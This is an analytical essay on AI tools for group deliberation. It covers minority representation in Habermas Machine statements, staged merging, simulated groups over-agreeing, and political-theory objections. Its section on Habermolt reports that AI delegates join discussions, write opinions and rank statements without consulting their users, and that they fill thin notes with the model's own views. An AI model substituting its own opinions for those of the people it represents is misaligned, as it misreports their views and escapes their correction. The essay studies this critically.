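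Finally, 0.36 is an average, and it would still be 0.36 if minorities had no weight in half the groups and a weight of 0.72 in the other half. Chooi and colleagues point out that the influence of minorities is an empirical finding that "only holds on average", and that nothing in the system guarantees it for a particular group.

### From five opinions to a thousand

The groups in these studies were small partly for a technical reason. Bakker and colleagues kept to groups of four or five because their model's prompt had room for only a handful of written opinions. They suggested getting around this limit by combining embeddings of the opinions instead of the opinions themselves, or by working in stages, as other researchers had done to summarise whole books. Later models can read a thousand opinions at once, but the statements they write may still fail to represent them all.

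In their essay, Tessler and colleagues expect that seeking the endorsement of a very large group could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Suppose each person has a 90% chance of accepting some specific commitment, independently of the others. All five members of a small group would accept it 59% of the time, but all 50 members of a larger group would accept it only about 0.5% of the time. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would therefore remove nearly every commitment. Averaging everyone's satisfaction avoids this problem, but then one dissenter in a thousand hardly affects the choice.

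Low and colleagues, who compared ten ways of writing a statement for their Habermolt website, also say that a text that stays close to everyone's views tends to be generic, while one that names an actor, a mechanism or a deadline loses some people's support. Their data only partly support this, because their two AI judges disagreed about whether the statement a model wrote when told to be specific represented users better or worse than the ordinary version.

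The largest test of whether minority views survive in big groups is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, from October 2025. It concerns summaries, which have more room for unpopular views than a consensus statement does. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They asked ten questions, five with two sides and five open-ended, and collected 300 opinions on each from people in the US.
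2. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.
3. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.
4. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models.

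They needed the fourth step because ordinary language models were poor judges. The best had an average correlation of about 0.20 with the human ratings, compared with 0.48 for the trained judge.

To test how well the models represented minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about the Trump administration's tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The scale covers eight points of the original ratings, so a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the scale from 1 to 5, which is noticeable, while a gap of 0.02 is close to negligible.

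The researchers then used embeddings to find unusual opinions, instead of asking people whether they felt in the minority. The gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, at least ten times as large as the gaps for randomly chosen people. But the two methods picked out mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. One participant who felt in the minority had written only that more data on tariffs was needed, which many others also thought. Another, who did not feel in the minority, argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The 2024 analysis defined the minority in a third way, by which side of the position statement a person was on. A system could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another.

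The main weakness is that the trained judge, rather than participants, scored the summaries of 1,000 opinions. The same judge scored all 18 models, so if it tends to underrate how well summaries match unusual or hesitant opinions, every model would appear to represent those opinions poorly. The agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence of a real failing than it seems. The study also had no critique round, the step that raised the minority's weight in 2024.

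Adding more opinions did not help much either. In the main test, the average score rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

### Merging groups in stages

The 2026 essay proposes combining opinions in stages instead of putting them all into one prompt. In its example, 1,000 residents discuss a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine writes a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Each of the 111 statements is written from only ten texts, so a person could check any of them in a few minutes. A resident could also trace where an idea dropped out. With a single prompt containing 1,000 opinions, it would be hard even to notice that the model had made up an opinion.

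Tessler and colleagues say the idea still needs testing. One thing to test is what happens to minority views from one stage to the next. If a minority lost a fifth of its remaining weight at each stage, it would lose about half its weight over three stages.

Voting at each stage also has a problem familiar from indirect elections. Suppose the side with six of the ten votes always wins. A faction then needs six people at a table, six tables in a cluster and six clusters, so 216 well-placed people could decide the outcome for 1,000. Seating people at random would prevent this, but it would also scatter minorities. A view held by 30% of the residents would have six or more supporters at only about five of the 100 tables, and almost certainly no cluster would have six such tables. Its supporters would have to rely on the statements from the other tables to include some of what they had said.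 If the process produced several statements instead of one, a large enough minority could have its own.

### When a delegate writes the opinion

Habermolt, which Low and colleagues described in May 2026, addresses a different limit, people's time. A user can leave the work to an AI delegate, which keeps notes from interviews with them. At regular intervals, the delegate looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges its notes sufficient for. It then writes an opinion and ranks the statements without asking the user. By the time of the report, 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

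The opinions that delegates wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. The average embedding similarity between two opinions in the same discussion (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction) was 0.745 for opinions written alone and 0.649 for those written after an interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that when the notes contain little about a topic, the model's own view of it fills the gap.

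The comparison is rough, because it includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. But if the effect is real, a minority view can disappear before anyone drafts or ranks a statement, and no voting rule can restore it.

Users can correct their delegates, and a weekly email invites them to check one recent action. Of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the website and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, and some probably never looked. Habermolt has no separate critique round and relies on these corrections instead, so the critique stage that helped minorities in 2024 hardly happens.

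Some of the votes are also placeholders. When a delegate adds a statement, the website puts it in the middle of everyone else's rankings until they next review the discussion.

### Simulated groups agree too much

If AI systems are to stand in for people, they should disagree about as often as people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this on 100 groups who had discussed a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task, in an online chat. In this puzzle, people see four cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and must pick the cards that could show the rule to be false. Shao gave each participant's first answer to a separate AI agent, had the agents discuss the puzzle, and compared how often all members of a group ended with the same answer in the human and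 AI groups.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which makes full agreement look rarer than it was among those who took part. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, 51.1% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups in a model's ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Shao chose this fairer comparison after seeing the results, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed a larger gap.

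Agreement also did not indicate accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers in the famous puzzle with neutral words so that the agents could not recognise it, 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of all reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

In a further test on the original puzzle, the agents could not see one another's messages. The chat mode's agreement rate fell from 87% to 31%, so most of its agreement came from the discussion. The reasoning mode still agreed 91% of the time, because copies of one model, working separately, mostly reached the same answer.

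Unlike most political questions, a logic puzzle has a right answer. Shao also tried the method on a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups, and there the agents stuck to their starting opinions more than the students did. That sample is too small to show much, and a far larger study of opinions suggests the opposite. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), including Michael Henry Tessler, had 2,788 Americans discuss 107 contested claims, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", in groups of four, and had seven models play the same people. The simulated groups converged much more than the real ones. Fine-tuning three small models on the human conversations reduced the excess convergence, but the models still did not reproduce how individuals changed their minds.

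The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts one person's ballot at a time, so the voters in its election cannot persuade one another as they could in a simulated discussion. But a single model fills in all five ballots, much as a single model gave all the answers in Shao's test without messages. If the model has learned a general standard for good statements, that standard may influence every ballot. The predicted ballots would then be more alike than the participants' real ones, and a dissenter's unusual ballot would be the first to be lost.

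Failing to predict dissent would do the most harm to voting rules that protect minorities. Suppose four people like a draft and the fifth detests it, but the model predicts that the fifth likes it too. Majority voting picks the draft either way. Under a veto rule, the error keeps a draft that the fifth person would have vetoed. A developer could therefore adopt a rule designed to protect dissenters and see little benefit, because the model never predicted their dissent.

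In the 2024 experiments, participants ranked the last four drafts themselves and could then object in writing, which gave them two chances to catch such errors. A system that relies on predicted votes throughout, as Habermolt usually does, lacks these checks unless users go back and look. Developers can measure the problem by asking a sample of participants to rank the same drafts, then comparing how often two real ballots differ with how often two predicted ballots differ.

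## Is agreement the right goal? Objections and replies

Nearly every test of these systems has treated a statement as better when the group endorses it more strongly. Several political theorists object to that goal, and they would still object if a model could predict everyone's vote perfectly.

### Was consensus Habermas's aim?

Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* gives the fullest criticism of the name "Habermas Machine". Habermas thought that people who give one another reasons must be open to agreeing. He called it strategic action when someone only wants to get their way and would threaten or flatter to do it. But it doesn't follow that an argument in good faith should end in agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and wrote that political disputes help us improve our beliefs. He also wanted every result, and the rules behind it, to stay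 open to challenge.

Suppose a town council argues for a month about closing a road and then splits seven to six. The debate may have gone well, because each side had to answer the other's reasons before the vote, but a system that scores endorsement would count it as a failure.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández's *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025) argues that participants changed their minds because an algorithm had calculated what they would accept, not because fellow citizens had persuaded them. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* raises related doubts about the kind of agreement a machine can produce. Bernard Reber calls the Habermas Machine "misnamed" and one of the last misinterpretations of Habermas before his death in 2026.

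The critics seem to be right about Habermas, which is a good reason to regret the tool's name but a weaker reason to reject the tool. A text that a group can endorse may be worth having whatever Habermas thought. Their claim about persuasion is also less certain than they suggest, because the statements included other members' reasons, which may have convinced some people.

Palomo Hernández also argues that the design does not let a group finish without an agreement. This is partly true, because a ranked vote among four drafts always produces a winner, even if everybody dislikes all four. But members could still give every statement the lowest rating, and in 2022 most of the divided rounds ended without unanimity. Organisers could fix the problem with the vote by adding "no statement" to the ballot. If a majority preferred that option to each of the drafts, it would win under the Schulze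 method and the group would publish nothing.

### Conflict as a normal part of politics

Chantal Mouffe thinks that reasoning cannot settle some political conflicts, and that democracy should let the two sides fight them out as legitimate opponents. Her objection would apply even if the statements were not called consensus statements. In a wage dispute, workers and employers could probably all endorse a paragraph saying that fair pay and a healthy firm depend on each other, but it would leave out the dispute over who gets the money, which would help whichever side is happy with things as they are.

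Oleart and Palomo Hernández would rather strengthen parties, trade unions and social movements than improve small panels of citizens. They think that collecting opinions from separate individuals in private hides the conflict between organised groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly compares such panels to "lossy representations", like a compressed photograph that keeps the main features and blurs the rest. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* observes that lasting disagreement remains on Pol.is but is by design not the focus.

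Tessler and colleagues reply that they mean something modest by "common ground". They take the term from linguistics, where it covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This would identify the real points of dispute, which the group could then vote on or negotiate. They cite Mouffe in support.

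The reply is convincing as an account of what a model could write. In the 2022 smoking example, the statement might have read: "We want smoking to stay banned in public places. Three of us would allow it at home, and one would ban it there too." The member who wanted a complete ban could have endorsed that. But the researchers trained their models on ratings of quality and on people's preferences between statements, neither of which specifically rewards including disagreement, and most groups got a text about what "we believe".

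In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) would require every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line naming a conflict of values that the group has not resolved. This is only a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that groups would like the results. It also suits disputes over policy better than disputes over power. People who disagree about speed limits will usually accept being called "we" in the same statement, but strikers may not want to sign any text with their employer until the strike is over.

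### People who never meet

In an essay in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods, each developing policy alone with the machine, which he doesn't think counts as deliberation. In his view, much of the useful work happens in the awkward moments that the machine removes, because a person's anger or distress shows the others what is at stake for that person. Palomo Hernández points out that participants only write twice and vote twice, always alone.

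Tessler and colleagues accept that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing. They argue that this matters more for some purposes, such as ending a feud, than for others, such as agreeing on the text of a document. They consider it an open empirical question whether a group will stand by a proposal and help carry it out without that trust. They also suggest a less drastic use, in which a human facilitator edits the machine's draft before showing it to the group.

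An AI can also help people while they talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of a chat assistant in divisive online political conversations. The assistant suggested ways to word messages, which users could accept, change or ignore. When one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak up for their views. Their positions on policy did not change, so a study that measured only agreement would have found no effect.

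Sætra is therefore right to object to the word "deliberation", which one of the machine's designers has already weakened to "minimally deliberative". The objection is also a reason not to use the machine by itself among people who have to go on living or working together. But it doesn't show that the statements are worse because the participants never met, and for many public questions the realistic alternative is an opinion poll, whose respondents don't meet either.

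### Fishkin's three-way trade-off

The main argument for doing without meetings is scale. Tessler and colleagues borrow a "trilemma" from James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll. Democracies want everyone to take part, everyone's voice to count equally, and people to think carefully about the issues, but it is hard to get all three at once. A mass vote includes everyone equally but asks for little thought. An online forum is open to all and may have real discussion, but organised interests can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives a few hundred people an equal and thoughtful discussion but leaves everyone else out. To show how long the thorough approach can take, Tessler and colleagues cite the reform of kidney allocation in the United States. Patients, doctors and advocates spent 20 years and many rounds of consultation producing a formula with ten variables,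 which was widely praised.

Large groups struggle to deliberate partly because speaking takes time. If 1,000 people share one hour, each can speak for 3.6 seconds. If they all write at once, as in the Habermas Machine's procedure, each can have five minutes. But 1,000 opinions of 65 words come to 65,000 words, the length of a novel, so hardly anybody but the model would read them all. The procedure increases participation largely by giving up the exchange of reasons between members, so it looks more like a different trade-off than a way to avoid one. Tessler and colleagues claim only that AI might help to "navigate" the trilemma. They also argue that a public decision usually affects far more people than could meet in person, so the benefits of meeting have to be weighed against the exclusion of everyone else.

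In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and his colleagues instead keep people talking in small groups and automate the moderator. They argue that deliberating changes people more than seeing parts of somebody else's deliberation, and that mere exposure to other views can backfire on polarised issues. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions with Stanford's automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators on several measures. Any number of these groups can meet at the same time, but they don't produce a joint text. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could be added to write one.

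AI might do more for equality by helping people to read and write. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that simplifies official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In its tests on documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, 92% to 96% of the sentences needed simplifying. A consultation that begins with such a document loses some participants before they can write an opinion. Helping people to write is riskier, because a model that words somebody's opinion may also supply part of it, as seems to have happened with the delegates on Habermolt.

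### Who chooses the questions and the rule

Palomo Hernández's most political objection is that Google's researchers made choices that belong to citizens. Robert Dahl held that members of a democratic body must themselves control its agenda. The researchers wrote sample questions for the model, which asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read and whether it would be a good idea to "further" increase taxes on corporations. The word "further" implies that taxes have already gone up. Palomo Hernández notes that there were no questions about regulating big technology companies. The researchers also published no definition of the extremist or offensive replies they tried to avoid.

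Palomo Hernández concedes that writing the questions isn't really part of the machine and that participants could choose their own, so this part of the objection applies to the experiments. He also calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian. That description fits the 2022 system's default rule but not the ranked voting that replaced it.

The objection to Google's ownership of the machine is harder to set aside. Google gains if the public comes to see AI as good for democracy, because people who worry less about AI will demand less regulation of it. Palomo Hernández offers no evidence that this interest affected the design, and says only that it would be irresponsible to assume it had not. Oleart and Palomo Hernández report that the designers do not intend to release the machine for public use. But somebody will release something similar, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the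 Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such tools. A town council that bought one probably could not check how it worked.

Tessler and colleagues reply that an explicit voting rule is a "transparent lever", which organisers can inspect and adjust. This is an advantage over a human chair, who makes the same kind of choice when deciding whose point goes into the minutes but seldom writes down the rule. However, the voting rule covers only the last step. Nobody can inspect the reward model in the same way, and it learned what people like from about 2,000 British crowd workers. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run these systems.

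Zaghouani has a practical proposal for the part that people can see. The system would score each draft on predicted endorsement, on how well it covers the main groups of opinion and minorities in particular, and on how much it leaves out of the criticisms that participants marked as important. Before the discussion starts, facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for each of the four weights and sign a record of them. The choice would still be political, but the people affected would be making it. The team behind the investment game faced a similar question when it considered writing protections for minorities into the AI's training score.

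### Predicted ballots in place of real ones

In the simulated election, a model fills in a ballot for each member. Even if every prediction were correct, the members would not have authorised the result, because they would not have taken part in the decision or shared responsibility for it, as voters do. Oleart and Palomo Hernández quote the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, for whom democracy owes its legitimacy more to "popular authorisation" than to the quality of its decisions.

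Another worry, which Palomo Hernández takes from the philosopher John Tasioulas, is that prediction treats preferences as the final measure of value. Deliberation is supposed to let people ask what they ought to want. The reward model uses only a person's first opinion, so it can't account for a later change of mind.

Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals, which participants may criticise, change or reject. In the 2024 experiments, the system used predicted ballots only to draw up a shortlist, and real people voted on it. A committee clerk who drafts motions has comparable power, and committees accept this because they can vote the motions down. Errors in the shortlist still matter, and the essay suggests addressing them by having the system consider a range of possible rankings for each person instead of one best guess, and ask the person a question when it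 is very unsure. The system also assumes that people write sincerely, but repeat users may learn to word their opinions to steer the result.

The objection applies mainly to systems that don't end in a real vote. Leaving out the vote is hard to justify, because ranking four statements takes each person a few minutes whether the group has five members or 1,000.

### When somebody misuses a statement

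Bakker and colleagues feared that somebody could pass off a statement as unanimous, and an organiser could do this without lying about any particular group. With the 2022 system, about 41% of divided groups reached unanimity. At that rate, an organiser who put a divisive question to five separate groups would have a 93% chance that at least one agreed unanimously, and could then publish that group's statement and leave out the other four. Human facilitators make this expensive, but a machine needs only 15 minutes per question.

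Oleart and Palomo Hernández use the term "participatory-washing" for institutions that stage citizen participation to make their own plans look democratic. In 2023 they observed a European Commission panel on "virtual worlds" that introduced its members to the metaverse through an artist's avatar and gave them virtual-reality goggles. The panel's recommendations were very friendly to business. This is one panel, described by two of its critics, and its members may simply have liked the technology. But the case shows that an organiser can influence the result by how it presents a subject, before anyone drafts a statement.

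Organisers could prevent the crudest abuses by announcing in advance how many groups will meet and by printing the members' ratings under every statement. A statement marked "Endorsed by three of four members" is hard to pass off as unanimous. Zaghouani would also let each participant challenge up to three passages per round as misrepresenting what they wrote, with extra challenges for people whose views are rare. Participants could also veto the final text under this proposal, though in a large group vetoes would make the text blander. To check where a passage came from, the system would rewrite it without a particular person's contribution and see whether it changed, much as the 2022 researchers left out some members' opinions.

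A statement can also honestly capture what people want and still change nothing, because somebody with power has to act on it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik published a commentary titled *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024) in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine paper.

### Would people take part?

All the participants in the 2022 and 2024 experiments had agreed to take part. To gauge wider public opinion, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas to match the adult population. They described 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as recruiting members, checking facts and summarising what people had said. Each respondent read six descriptions, with three tasks randomly assigned to an AI and three to a human. After each, they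 said how interested they would be in joining such a session and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task (interval 0.26 to 0.34), and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower. The drop in interest is clear but small, about 0.15 standard deviations. A randomly chosen answer about a human-run session would show more interest than one about an AI-run session about 54% of the time.

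The penalty was larger for respondents who rated AI as riskier for society, growing by 0.13 points for each point on the risk scale. It was 0.04 for someone two points below the average level of concern and 0.56 for someone two points above it. Income and education made no significant difference to interest in taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore warn of a new "deliberative divide", in which people who distrust AI stay away.

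In an analysis that was not planned in advance, people objected to AI especially for summarising, organising arguments and combining opinions, which are the tasks a consensus system performs. They objected much less to its use for checking facts, although language models have a worse reputation among experts for this.

People in the survey reacted to short descriptions and did not use a system. Each person also saw human and AI versions side by side, which may have drawn attention to the difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more favourable, as the 2024 results suggest, but point out that most people invited to a real event would not have that experience when they decided whether to come. Evidence on how people react when they see the output is limited. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*,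 people rated real answers from the BBC programme *Question Time* alongside AI imitations. Most doubted that AI could add anything valuable to public debate, yet supported using it if this was done openly. After the researchers revealed which answers were imitations, more than 90% kept their opinion. Those who changed it became more favourable to AI in debates and saw a greater need for regulation.

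For a citizens' assembly, who stays away matters more than how much interest falls on average. A group like the 2023 online assembly can match the country on age, region and other demographics but still include too few people who distrust AI, who are the most likely to object to how it represents them. Organisers could add a question about AI to the recruitment survey and use the answers to balance the group, but they would still have to persuade the sceptics to come.
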